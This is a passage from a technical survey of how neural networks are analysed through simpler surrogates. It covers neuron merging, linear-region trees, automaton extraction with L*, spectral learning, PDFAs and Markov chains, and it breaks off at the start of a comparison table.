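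Compression can shrink a network much further, but it doesn't guarantee that properties proved for the smaller network also hold for the original. One network with six layers of 1,000 neurons shrank by 61.7% and lost only 0.01% accuracy. DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the original but finished on the smaller network in under 21 minutes.

### Splitting a network into its linear regions

A surrogate can also be exact. Each possible on/off pattern of the ReLUs applies to one region of inputs, where the output follows a single linear formula. Schlüter (2025), in *Towards Formal Explainability*, converts a network into a binary decision tree made of these regions. Each test in the tree checks which side of a linear boundary the input lies on, and each leaf holds the formula for its region.

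For the two-neuron example, the tree first tests whether x₁ − 2x₂ is above zero and then whether 3x₁ − x₂ is. If both are above zero, the output is 5x₁ − 5x₂. If only the second is, the output is 3x₁ − x₂, and if neither is, it is 0. The remaining case, where only the first is above zero, can't occur when the inputs are non-negative, and Schlüter's method prunes such branches. The largest outputs in the three regions are 10, 5 and 0, so the limit of 10 holds without any replay or refinement.

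A complete tree can become too large to store because the number of regions grows so quickly. Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and n such boundaries in a space with d dimensions produce at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 neurons per layer, so its first layer can produce up to 2,369,936 regions. Each later layer can divide every existing region into up to that many more, which gives a limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ over six layers. Trained networks presumably have far fewer regions, but still soon too many for a complete tree to be stored.

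The number of pieces falls quickly when fewer inputs vary. When only two vary, the same first layer produces at most 1,276 pieces. Schlüter uses such two-dimensional slices to draw a network's exact decision boundaries, but a proof on a slice covers only the inputs on it.

### Later methods and current verifiers

More recent merging methods bound the error from both sides. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used in CORA, a verification toolbox. CORA computes the range of every neuron over the allowed inputs, removes neurons with similar ranges, and adds an interval to the next layer that covers the removed neurons' combined contribution. In the two-neuron example, removing the first neuron leaves max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) plus some number between 0 and 4. Because the interval covers errors in both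 directions, the network doesn't need to be rewritten first.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses this kind of refinement to explain individual decisions. The method searches for a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the network's label however the other features vary within a given distance. Each refinement can split groups of merged neurons but can't merge neurons that were separate, so the refined surrogate's possible outputs always lie within the previous surrogate's.

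Smaller networks could also make it easier to check verifiers' results, which matters because verifiers have bugs. One VNN-COMP 2025 benchmark had a counterexample deliberately planted in every query, yet one verifier reported 12 of the properties as proved and another reported 18. A verifier can guard against such errors by producing a proof for a separate program to check, but these proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher, Isac and colleagues propose proving the property for the merged network, then proving that this network over-approximates the original. They expect the two proofs together to be much shorter than a direct proof, but have not yet measured this.

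Merging is no longer faster than the best verifiers on the ACAS Xu networks, where it first succeeded. At VNN-COMP 2025, three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) each solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries directly, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Elboher and colleagues' merging tool had solved 58 of 90 with a limit of 20 hours. The queries and machines differed, but the 2025 limit was about 600 times shorter, and nnenum solved its queries without a graphics processor.

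According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best verifiers now rely on bound propagation combined with branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how this works in α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2025. The verifier computes a linear function that is never above the network's safety margin on a box of inputs. If its minimum on the box is positive, the property holds there. If not, the verifier splits the box and tries again on the parts, where the linear function fits more closely. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. This method also approximates and then refines, but it simplifies the calculation on each box and keeps all the neurons. None of the seven entrants' descriptions, including CORA's, mentions merging neurons.

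Verifiers have more room to improve on larger networks. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN left 71 of 200 queries unsolved on two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 75 of 200 on two small vision transformers. Merging might help with such networks, since Ashok and colleagues found that wider networks shrink more. But Liu and colleagues tested NARv only with Marabou and Planet, and left combining it with bound-propagation verifiers to future work.

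## Learning an automaton by querying the network

Merging neurons requires the network's weights and an input of fixed size. For a recurrent classifier, an analyst can instead use Angluin's L* algorithm to learn a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), with the network as the teacher. The analyst can answer a membership query simply by running the network on the sequence. Equivalence queries are harder because a single run cannot answer one, so the analyst needs a substitute for the exact equivalence check.

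### How L* builds a hypothesis

L* records the network's verdicts in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each cell holds the verdict on the prefix followed by the suffix. L* provisionally assigns prefixes with identical rows to the same state. Prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because the network's verdicts differ when the same suffix is added to both.

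Suppose a network reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those in which the number of a's is divisible by three. The table starts with the empty string as its only prefix and suffix. L* also tries each prefix with one more letter, to find where the transitions lead. The network accepts the empty string and "b" but rejects "a". No prefix in the table has the same row as "a", so L* adds "a" as a prefix. The network also rejects the extensions "aa" and "ab", so their rows match that of "a".

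Every extension now matches some prefix, so L* can propose a DFA as its hypothesis. This DFA has two states, an accepting state where it starts and a rejecting state that it enters at the first "a" and never leaves. It agrees with the network on all five strings tried so far, but it rejects "aaa", which the network accepts.

When L* receives "aaa" as a counterexample, it looks for the point where the hypothesis went wrong. The hypothesis puts "a" and "aa" in the same state, so adding an "a" to either should give the same verdict. But the network rejects "aa" and accepts "aaa". The suffix "a" therefore separates the two prefixes, and in the version of L* that Weiss and colleagues describe, it becomes a new column. "aa" now has a row of its own, which makes it a third state:

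| Prefix | Verdict on the prefix itself | Verdict after one more "a" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| a | reject | reject |
| aa | reject | accept |

The row for the extension "aaa" matches that of the empty string, and the row for "aab" matches that of "aa". The second hypothesis therefore counts the a's in threes, as the network does. L* queried the network on only 11 different strings.

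Each counterexample adds at least one state, so a network that behaves exactly like an n-state DFA can produce at most n − 1 of them. L* always proposes the smallest DFA that fits the answers so far. Weiss and colleagues point out that the result is therefore never more complicated than the network's own behaviour. A DFA has many states only if the network distinguishes that many cases.

### Answering the equivalence query by random sampling

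The simplest substitute for an equivalence query is to run the network and the hypothesis on random strings. The first string on which they disagree is a counterexample. If they agree on enough strings, the analyst accepts the hypothesis. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use a formula for "enough" that goes back to Angluin. After n earlier equivalence queries, the number of samples is

(1/ε)(ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) ln 2).

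Suppose the hypothesis disagrees with the network on a random string with probability at least ε. The probability that N samples all miss the disagreement is at most (1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN). With N from the formula, this last bound equals γ/2^(n+1), which is γ/2 for the first query, γ/4 for the second, and so on. These bounds add up to at most γ, so the probability of ever accepting such a hypothesis is at most γ, however many queries L* makes. With a fixed sample size, each further query would add the same risk.

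Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both ε and γ to 0.0005, so the first query takes about 16,600 samples and the tenth about 29,100. These numbers are fairly small because the test only has to detect a disagreement. Estimating the rate of disagreement to within 0.0005 would take 16.6 million samples with the bound they use for plain random testing.

The guarantee covers only the distribution that the samples come from. Weiss and colleagues show how weak such a guarantee can be, using networks that recognise balanced parentheses with letters in between. The alphabet has 28 symbols, so a random four-symbol string is "(())" about once in 615,000 tries. A DFA that handles only shallow nesting will therefore agree with the network on almost every random string. In 400 seconds, random sampling produced DFAs that handled nesting to depths of 2 and 3 for two such networks.

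Random sampling does work on simpler languages. It was enough for all seven Tomita grammars, a common benchmark of small languages over the symbols 0 and 1, and took about ten seconds for each.

### Comparing the automaton with the network's hidden states

White-box access lets the search for a counterexample use the network's state vectors. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of these vectors into regions and treat each region as a state of a second surrogate. To find a transition, they take the first state vector that reached a region, feed the network one more symbol, and see which region the new vector falls in. They then explore this second surrogate and the L* hypothesis in parallel, starting from the empty string.

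The hypothesis has no redundant states, so if the two surrogates are equivalent, each region corresponds to exactly one state of the hypothesis. The search looks for two kinds of conflict:

- **Different verdicts.** The network accepts a string that the hypothesis rejects, or the reverse. The string is a counterexample.
- **One region, two states.** Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. Some suffix then makes the hypothesis accept one string and reject the other, while the region-based surrogate has to treat them alike. The network's verdicts on the two extended strings show which surrogate is wrong. If it is the hypothesis, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise the region is too coarse, and the method splits it.

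A support vector machine makes the split. This standard classifier places the boundary between two groups of points, which may be curved here, as far from both groups as it can. It separates the vector that caused the conflict from the others in its region, and each split adds exactly one region. The number of regions therefore doesn't depend on how many values the state vector has, unlike with Omlin and Giles's equal intervals.

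Every counterexample found this way is real, because the network's output confirms it. But if the search finds none, the two surrogates merely agree, and they can both be wrong. In the worked example, the regions might separate the empty string from "a" but put "aa" in the same region as "a". The two-state hypothesis also puts "a" and "aa" together, so there is no conflict. The search doesn't continue from a region it has already explored, so it never tries "aaa" and accepts the wrong hypothesis.

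Weiss and colleagues take two precautions against stopping too early. Their first split cuts the space along the ten dimensions where the conflicting vectors differ most, creating up to 1,024 regions. They also check extra strings before accepting any hypothesis, using either a pair of strings, one known to be accepted and one known to be rejected, or 100 random strings. Without these precautions, most of the DFAs had only about two states, and on average they agreed with their networks on 55% to 74% of random ten-symbol strings.

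### What Weiss and colleagues found

On the two parentheses networks, the hidden-state search reached a nesting depth of 8 in the same 400 seconds. Its DFAs agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings, compared with 87% and 94% for random sampling. Its counterexamples were also easier to read. The search found "(())" in about a second, while the random sampler took 33 seconds to find "(()i)ma".

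Weiss and colleagues published an extended version of their paper in 2024 with a larger test. They generated 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and trained six networks on each, using two common types of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs. They limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In every setting where the networks had perfect test accuracy, the extracted DFAs matched them on all the strings tried, including strings of 1,000 symbols. The smallest LSTMs averaged only 91% test accuracy on the ten-state languages. The DFAs extracted from them averaged 68 states and agreed with the networks on 88% to 92% of strings.

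They ran two older methods on the same networks. On the easiest LSTMs, dividing each state value into two intervals took 100 seconds and gave DFAs with nearly 17,000 states, while L* took 7 seconds and gave DFAs with 11 states. Grouping the state vectors by k-means clustering worked as well as L* on the GRUs that had learned five-state languages. On the LSTMs, its average agreement ranged from 65% to 98%.

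Three networks in Weiss and colleagues' 2018 paper had perfect accuracy on both training and test data but had not learned the intended language. One was the email network that accepted "25.net". The other two had trained on 20,000 strings each.

| Intended language | A string the network wrongly accepts | States in the last DFA within 400 s | Agreement with the network on its training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
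| Simple email addresses | "25.net" | 134 | Close to chance |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters in between | "aca11" | 118 | 100% |
| Simple lists in the JSON data format | "[S," (never closed) | 441 | 100% |

In the digits case, L* proposed the correct DFA for the intended language after 9.5 seconds. Anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the network had learned the language. The search took another 85 seconds to find the counterexample "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

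Because L* is this thorough, it slows down as the DFA grows. Weiss and colleagues report that extraction can take a long time for some networks and yield more than 30,000 states, so they limit time or size and use the last hypothesis. In the extended version, they tried longer time limits on 40 networks with test accuracies of only 74% to 79%. Raising the limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average DFA size from 113–141 states to 728–830, but agreement with the network rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

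In every 1,000-second run, L* spent more than 314 seconds filling in its table after a single counterexample. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, so they were not the bottleneck. Weiss and colleagues suggest replacing L* with a more efficient variant such as TTT, which they had not tried.

### Conformance testing

Engineers use conformance testing to check that a device behaves like the finite-state machine in its specification. Here the L* hypothesis serves as the specification and the network as the device. For each state of the hypothesis, the tester runs a string that leads to that state and then tries further symbols, so the tests cover states that a random string would rarely reach.

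If the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states, conformance testing is guaranteed to find a counterexample if one exists. But *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) notes that this limit is hard or impossible to determine in practice, and that the amount of testing grows exponentially with the limit. If the network might have three more states than the hypothesis, the tester has to try every sequence of up to four symbols from every state. With the 38 characters of the email language, that is more than two million sequences per state.

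*Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) gives up the guarantee but still tests from every state. The example in its code repository, DES-Lab's *Black-Box Extraction of RNN's Input-Output Behaviour via Automata Learning*, runs 200 random walks of six symbols each from every state of the hypothesis. These tests need no access to the network's state vectors.

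The repository compares the three kinds of equivalence query on a GRU trained on one of the Tomita grammars, the language of strings that repeat "10" any number of times. Weiss and colleagues' method extracted a DFA with 3 states, random sampling one with 8, and conformance testing one with 26 before it stopped at a limit of ten rounds. The smallest DFA for the intended language has 3 states, so the 3-state DFA probably describes what the network should have learned. It does not describe the network correctly, because conformance testing found strings on which the 26-state DFA agreed with the network and the two smaller DFAs did not.

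Weiss and colleagues report that their method extracted the correct grammar from all seven of their Tomita networks, in under a second each. But a DFA that matches the intended language is evidence about the network only if the search would have found a difference between the two, and on this GRU it didn't. The GRU comparison covers one network, and DES-Lab doesn't report how often that network's mistakes would come up in ordinary use. Such errors can be quick to find, though. For a parentheses network, the same repository lists nine strings that a rival method's DFA got wrong, each found in 0.14 seconds or less.

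A stronger test may also make the surrogate less useful. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, applied the same method to the networks of the TAYSIR competition. From one network they extracted an 18-state DFA that was wrong on only 0.0002% of the validation strings. A stronger test then found many counterexamples, and the DFA grew substantially. They suspect that the network was trained on a language with a small DFA and failed to generalise perfectly. The 18-state DFA is better for predicting the network's usual output, but an analyst looking for failures would want the counterexamples, because they are probably the network's mistakes.

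### When the network's language is not regular

L* can stop with an exact answer only if the network's language is regular, meaning that some DFA accepts the same strings as the network. The language of balanced parentheses is not regular. A DFA with n states can distinguish at most n depths of nesting, so beyond some depth it must treat two depths as the same and get some strings wrong. Each counterexample therefore lets L* handle one more level of nesting, but a deeper counterexample always exists. In Weiss and colleagues' experiments, each successive DFA handles nesting one level deeper than the last.

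Weiss and colleagues also tested the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They trained the network to predict the next symbol, using only strings in the language, and then turned it into a classifier that accepts a string if the network gives every symbol, and the end of the string, a probability of at least 0.1. This conversion discards the probabilities, which learning a PDFA would keep. In 400 seconds, L* reached DFAs that were correct for up to 20 of each letter. Finding each counterexample took less than 5 seconds, but building the last three hypotheses took 46, 54 and 63 seconds.

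Mistakes by the network can also cause an endless series of larger DFAs. Both causes appeared in one run with three kinds of brackets. The first 24 hypotheses were fairly tidy approximations, and the last of them had 26 states and handled many nestings up to depth three. The next counterexample produced a DFA with 47 states that accepted some strings with brackets in the wrong order, and the network accepted at least one of these too. An analyst couldn't tell the two causes apart from the number of states alone, but could by examining individual strings.

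The running time of L* also depends on the length of the longest counterexample. When Weiss and colleagues sampled strings from the bracket network's own predictions, they found a counterexample in under a second, but it was 57 symbols long. L* was still processing it when the 400 seconds ran out, and never produced another hypothesis. Their method therefore returns the shortest counterexample available.

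Since L* may never finish, it needs a stopping rule. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe a method by Mayr and Yovine that limits the number of states and the length of the strings in membership queries. Muškardin and colleagues instead limited the number of learning rounds and replaced L* with the KV algorithm, which adds states one at a time, making it easier to stop early. For three TAYSIR networks whose languages were not regular, they stopped learning after 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds, and the resulting DFAs were wrong on 0.007% to 0.014% of the validation strings.

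Adding states to the automaton may improve its accuracy only slightly. For another TAYSIR network, which may have learned a language with nesting, a 200-state DFA had an error rate of 0.12% and a 7,708-state DFA had an error rate of 0.075%. For one network, stopping the learning at different points did not change the accuracy, and Muškardin and colleagues found no meaningful structure in it.

If learning stops because it reaches a limit, the last hypothesis has not passed an equivalence query, so the guarantee from random sampling doesn't apply to it. Its error rate has to be measured separately on fresh strings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues often avoid this problem by checking the property on each hypothesis during learning instead of waiting for a final DFA. When they extracted the DFA first, it had 319 states on average, compared with 26 when they checked during learning.

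### Extension to small transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, processes all the symbols of its input together. It has no state vector that it updates after each symbol, so the hidden-state search has nothing to divide into regions. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) study small transformers that classify strings. They train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then apply L* with Weiss and colleagues' search to the recurrent network.

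Zhang and colleagues train the recurrent network to reproduce one of the transformer's internal vectors as well as its verdicts. A transformer of this type places a special marker in front of the string and computes its verdict from the vector for that marker. They train the recurrent network so that its final state is close to this 32-value vector, and copy the transformer's last layer to turn the state into a verdict. Without this alignment, the final DFA's agreement with the transformer fell from 97% to 93% on one Tomita grammar and from 76% to 51% on another.

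The experiments covered 16 regular languages: the seven Tomita grammars, binary numbers divisible by 2, 3, 4 or 5, and five others, including strings with limited nesting. The transformer was a small version of BERT, a widely used text-classification model, trained on a few thousand strings per language. On eight languages, the DFA agreed with the transformer on every test string. On three more, which the transformer had learned with 92% to 98% accuracy, the two agreed on 95% to 99% of test strings.

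On the other five languages, the transformer was right only about half the time, no better than guessing. At least four of these require a count that restarts after reaching some number, as in the worked example with a's in threes. The transformer did learn to recognise binary numbers divisible by 2 and by 4, where only the last one or two digits matter, but not those divisible by 3 or 5. For four of the five languages it hadn't learned, the DFA agreed with it between 69% and 76% of the time. Zhang and colleagues consider this well above chance, which they put at 50%, but they don't report how often the transformer accepted strings. If it accepted 70% of them, a one-state DFA that accepts everything would also agree with it 70% of the time.

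For parity, the remaining language, the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on only 50% of strings, yet the DFA extracted from the recurrent network agreed with the transformer on 99.6%. A DFA that faithfully described the recurrent network would also have agreed with the transformer about half the time, so the two steps can't both have been accurate. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the result.

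They also found that the DFAs had around 30 states for languages the transformer had trouble with, although fewer than ten would usually be enough. They take this as a sign that the transformer memorised particular sequences instead of learning the rule. That may be right, but L* queried the recurrent network, so some of the extra states could come from that network's imitation of the transformer. When a DFA is learned directly from a network, every state reflects a difference in that network's own classifications. Learning through an intermediate network loses this property.

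Only the hidden-state search requires the intermediate network. L*, random sampling and conformance testing need only the original network's outputs, so Muškardin and colleagues ran their method on the competition's transformers in the same way as on its recurrent networks.

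## Building a probabilistic model of a sequence network

A DFA records only whether a network accepts a sequence. But many sequence networks output a probability for every possible next symbol, and an analyst needs those probabilities to find out how often such a network leaves a tag unclosed. Weighted automata, PDFAs and Markov chains all include these probabilities.

### The Hankel matrix

Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, give an example of a weighted automaton with two states and the symbols a and b:

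- the starting vector is (1, 0) and the final vector is (0, 1/4);
- M_a has rows (1/2, 1/6) and (0, 1/4);
- M_b has rows (0, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/4).

Reading "a" turns the starting vector into (1, 0)·M_a = (1/2, 1/6). Multiplying that by the final vector gives 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24, the score of "a". For "ab", the next vector is (1/2, 1/6)·M_b = (1/24, 5/24), and the score is 5/24 × 1/4 = 5/96.

Spectral learning works in the other direction and recovers the matrices from the scores. It starts from the Hankel matrix, which has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix. Each cell holds the score of the prefix followed by the suffix. L* uses a table with the same layout, but with verdicts in the cells. For the example, the corner of the Hankel matrix with the shortest strings looks like this, in units of 1/96:

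| Prefix | Suffix (empty) | Suffix a | Suffix b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| b | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The row for "a" is the average of the rows for the empty string and "b". Only two rows are independent, so the rank is 2, the same as the number of states. The full matrix is infinite, but its rank is still 2.

In general, the score of a prefix followed by a suffix is the product of two vectors, one that depends only on the prefix and one that depends only on the suffix. With r states, each vector has r entries, so the rank can't exceed r.

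Conversely, if the rank is r, then r states are enough. Each state corresponds to one of r prefixes whose rows are linearly independent. Adding a symbol to one of these prefixes gives a longer prefix whose row is a linear combination of the r chosen rows, and the coefficients form one row of the symbol's matrix. The rank is therefore the least number of states a weighted automaton needs to produce these scores.

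In the example, we can pick the prefixes "b" and the empty string. The row for "a" is half the row for the empty string plus half the row for "b", and the row for "ba" is a quarter of the row for "b", so the new M_a has rows (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1/4). The same steps give M_b the rows (0, 1) and (1/12, 1/4). The starting vector is (1, 0), and the final vector holds the scores of the empty string and "b", (0, 1/12). This automaton also gives 1/24 for "a" and 5/96 for "ab". But the weights leaving its first state add up to 2, so unlike the original's weights, they are not probabilities.

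### Spectral learning from a trained network

Eyraud and Ayache (2021), in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach*, apply this to recurrent networks in four steps:

1. Choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of suffixes.
2. Query the network for the probability of each prefix followed by each suffix, and store the results in a matrix H. For each symbol σ, fill a second matrix H_σ in the same way, with σ inserted between prefix and suffix.
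3. Approximate H by a product PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows.
4. Compute each symbol's matrix as M_σ = P⁺H_σS⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none.

Step 3 uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, each weighted by its singular value. Keeping the r terms with the largest singular values gives the closest matrix of rank r. This truncation is necessary because a trained network's Hankel matrix is rarely exactly low-rank.

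The analyst has to choose the strings and the rank. Eyraud and Ayache tested both choices on networks trained on 62 datasets. They measured the share of predictions on which the surrogate's most likely next symbol differed from the network's. On the 48 datasets that came from random finite-state machines, this error rate averaged 34% with strings drawn uniformly at random and 26% with strings sampled from the network. Larger sets of strings also helped in most cases.

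As the rank increased, the error usually fell quickly, then rose again and often settled well above its lowest value. Step 4 is a likely reason, because the pseudo-inverses divide by the singular values that were kept, and dividing by very small ones magnifies small irregularities in the matrix.

The singular values typically drop steeply and then level off, which suggests a rank at which to stop. Eyraud and Ayache report that the rank at the end of this drop gives results close to the best. That is often true, but on 13 of the 48 synthetic datasets the error rate at that rank was more than 20 percentage points above the best one. It is safer to try several ranks and compare them on fresh strings.

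The method did much worse on the other 14 datasets, which came from the SPiCe competition and mostly involve natural language, software and biology. Even at the best settings, the surrogate's top prediction differed from the network's 67% of the time on average.

A negative score for a string is another sign of a problem. The procedure doesn't force the scores to be probabilities, even though the network's outputs are. Such a surrogate can still rank the likely next symbols, but it can't be used in a model checker that requires probabilities.

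*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) uses every string of up to θ symbols, so there is no need to choose among them. It bounds the surrogate's error on these strings by the error of the truncated matrix times a factor that is polynomial in θ, the number of symbols and the rank. But the stated factor leaves out the smallest retained singular value, although the recovery step divides by it. The matrix also becomes very large. With 20 symbols and θ = 4, there are already 168,421 strings, and the matrix has about 28 billion cells. The paper gives only a proof sketch and does not run the method on a real transformer.

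### Learning a PDFA by merging prefixes

A PDFA has a single current state, which makes it easier to follow than a weighted automaton, and its weights are always probabilities. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to learn one. Each cell of the algorithm's table holds the probability of the suffix's last symbol, given everything before it. Whole-string probabilities are close to zero for all long strings, so using them would make very different prefixes look alike.

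L* merges prefixes with identical rows, but a network almost never gives exactly the same probabilities after two different prefixes. Weiss and colleagues therefore merge prefixes if no cell in their rows differs by more than a tolerance t, usually 0.1. If two prefixes match but stop matching when the same symbol is added to both, the algorithm adds a column that separates them. As in L*, a counterexample adds new prefixes to the table. A counterexample here is a string after which the probabilities from the PDFA and the network differ by more than t.

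Matching within a tolerance isn't transitive. Suppose t is 0.15 and the probability that the sequence continues is 0.4 after one prefix, 0.5 after a second and 0.6 after a third. The second prefix matches both of the others, but they don't match each other, so the algorithm has to group the second with one or the other.

*Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) shows that this choice can change the size of the PDFA. Suppose that "a" leads from the 0.4 state to the 0.5 state, from there to the 0.6 state, and from the 0.6 state back to itself. If 0.5 and 0.6 share a group, "a" always stays inside the group, and the PDFA needs two states. If 0.4 and 0.5 share a group, "a" stays inside the group from 0.4 but leaves it from 0.5. A deterministic machine allows only one transition per symbol from each state, so the group has to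 split, and the PDFA needs three states.

Weiss and colleagues handle this by splitting groups until every pair in a group is within the tolerance and each symbol leads from a group to only one other group. The PDFA then stays within the tolerance on every prefix in the table, even if the algorithm stops early. But its states still depend partly on how the algorithm happened to form the groups.

### Replacing the tolerance with a congruence

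Carrasco and colleagues replace the tolerance with a transitive relation. One option is quantisation, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals. Two distributions match if, for every symbol, both probabilities fall in the same interval. Two prefixes are equivalent if their distributions match after every possible continuation.

This relation is a congruence, so it is transitive, and equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when the same symbol follows both. Each prefix therefore belongs to exactly one group, and each symbol leads from each group to exactly one group. Carrasco and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many groups and the equivalence queries are exact, their version of L* terminates with the smallest PDFA that matches the network in this sense.

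In the example above, κ = 3 puts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in the same interval, so one state is enough. With κ = 7, each falls in a different interval. Probabilities in the same interval then differ by at most 1/7, or about 0.143, so the result also meets the tolerance of 0.15.

Quantisation, however, separates nearly equal values that fall on either side of a boundary. With κ = 5, 0.199 and 0.201 don't match. Weiss and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a tolerance. Other congruences avoid the boundaries by ignoring the exact probabilities. For example, two distributions can match if they have the same most likely symbol, or if they give nonzero probability to the same symbols. The second criterion is enough if the property is only about which sequences are possible.

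Either method can fail to finish even when a very small PDFA would be accurate enough. Suppose a network outputs only a's. It continues with probability 0.4 after 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, with growing gaps, and with probability 0.6 after any other number of a's. A one-state PDFA that always continues with probability 0.5 is never off by more than 0.1. But no finite grouping of the prefixes works with t = 0.15, because for any two prefixes of the listed lengths, adding some number of a's to both makes their continuation probabilities differ by 0.2. Quantisation with κ = 7 has the same problem.

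In practice, analysts often stop the learning early. In *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) tried values of κ from 10 to 100,000 on ten networks. The PDFAs they submitted had 4 to 218 states and took 4 to 37 minutes to learn. None passed the sampling test that would have given it a PAC guarantee, and running the extraction for hours produced worse surrogates.

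Two distributions can also be within a small tolerance t on every symbol and still be far apart overall. With 20 symbols, suppose one distribution gives probability 0.1 to each of the first ten and another gives 0.1 to each of the last ten. They differ by 0.1 on every symbol, so they match at t = 0.1, but their total variation distance is 1. The bound on how errors build up over a sequence uses the total variation distance, so an analyst can't simply use t in its place.

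### How accurate the learned PDFAs are

Weiss and colleagues tested networks trained on three small languages in which the next symbol can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back. Their algorithm recovered the exact structure of all three, with 9, 5 and 4 states, in 15 to 73 seconds. The surrogates' most likely next symbol always matched the network's. Spectral learning was almost as accurate, but its best surrogates had 44 to 80 states.

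They also tested ten networks trained on SPiCe datasets. With a tolerance of t = 0.1, one PDFA passed the equivalence test with a single state, although its top prediction was wrong 38% of the time. After they halved the tolerance and stopped ignoring rare strings, the PDFA had 152 states and an error rate of 9%. If a tiny surrogate passes the test almost at once, the tolerance is probably too large.

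None of the other nine passed the test, and seven of them stopped at or near the limit of 5,000 prefixes, with almost as many states. Across all ten networks, the PDFAs' error rate averaged 37%, compared with 47% for spectral learning.

A much simpler surrogate, the n-gram model, did better than both. It predicts the next symbol from the last n − 1, using counts from sampled text. With five million samples per network, n-grams averaged 25% and were the most accurate on six of the ten networks. They did badly on the three small languages, with error rates of 12% to 19%, because the symbols needed to predict the next one can lie outside any fixed window. An n-gram model takes little compute to build, so it is a useful baseline for any learned automaton.

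### Markov chains from hidden states

With white-box access, an analyst can build a Markov chain from the network's hidden states instead of querying it on chosen strings. This approach to recurrent networks goes back to Du, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *DeepStellar*, and to their earlier testing tool, which Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, describe in detail. The construction has four steps:

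1. Run the network on its training data and record its state vector after every input symbol.
2. Reduce the vectors to k dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most.
3. Divide each dimension into m equal intervals, which gives m^k cells, and treat each cell as a state of the chain.
4. Count the moves between cells and divide each count by the total number of moves out of its starting cell.

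*DeepSeer* (2023) avoids the grid because its number of cells grows exponentially with k, as it did for Omlin and Giles, and because new inputs can produce vectors outside its range. It instead groups the vectors with a Gaussian mixture model, a clustering method that fits a set of bell-shaped distributions to the data. Principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variation, but these aren't necessarily the ones that affect the output. *DeepCover* (2024) replaces it with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate the network's predicted labels. *LUNA* (2023) applies the same basic steps to large language models.

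The number of clusters matters a great deal, as a small example shows. Suppose the recorded states fall into three clusters, A, B and E, where E means that the network has made an error and the run ends. The counts are:

| From | To A | To B | To E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The chain moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to E with probability 0.2. Starting from A, it therefore reaches an error within two steps with probability 0.02.

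Using too few clusters might merge A and B. The merged cluster has 225 moves, 5 of them to E, so the chain gives an error probability of about 0.022 at every step. That is nine times too low for a run that has just reached B. For a run in A, the chain predicts an error within two steps with probability 0.044, more than twice the original estimate.

With too many clusters, B might be split into five, each with five moves. If the true error probability is still 0.2, each of these clusters has about a one in three chance of showing no errors (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). For a cluster with no errors, the chain assigns zero probability to an error on the next step, even though five error-free moves are consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error probability as high as 0.45.

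Even a reasonable number of clusters can hide a dependence on earlier steps. Suppose that only one of the 20 runs that entered B from A moved to E on the next step, while four of the five runs that had stayed in B moved to E. The error rates are then 5% and 80%, but the chain uses 20% for both. With the 5% rate, the probability of an error within two steps of A is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, a quarter of the chain's estimate. An analyst can detect this dependence by counting sequences of three clusters and checking whether the step after B depends on the cluster before it. If it does, B needs to be split.

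Du and colleagues call their model an over-approximation, but only of the runs they recorded. Every recorded run is a path through the model, but a new input can cause an unrecorded move. A proof that the model never reaches E therefore does not prove that the network never reaches E.

The probabilities also depend on the inputs. If the recorded data contain few difficult inputs, moves to E will be rare for that reason alone. The 2018 version keeps separate transition probabilities for different kinds of input, which makes the model a Markov decision process instead of a Markov chain. This version needs more data because it divides the same moves among more counts.

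### Choosing between them

| | Weighted automaton | PDFA | Markov chain from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
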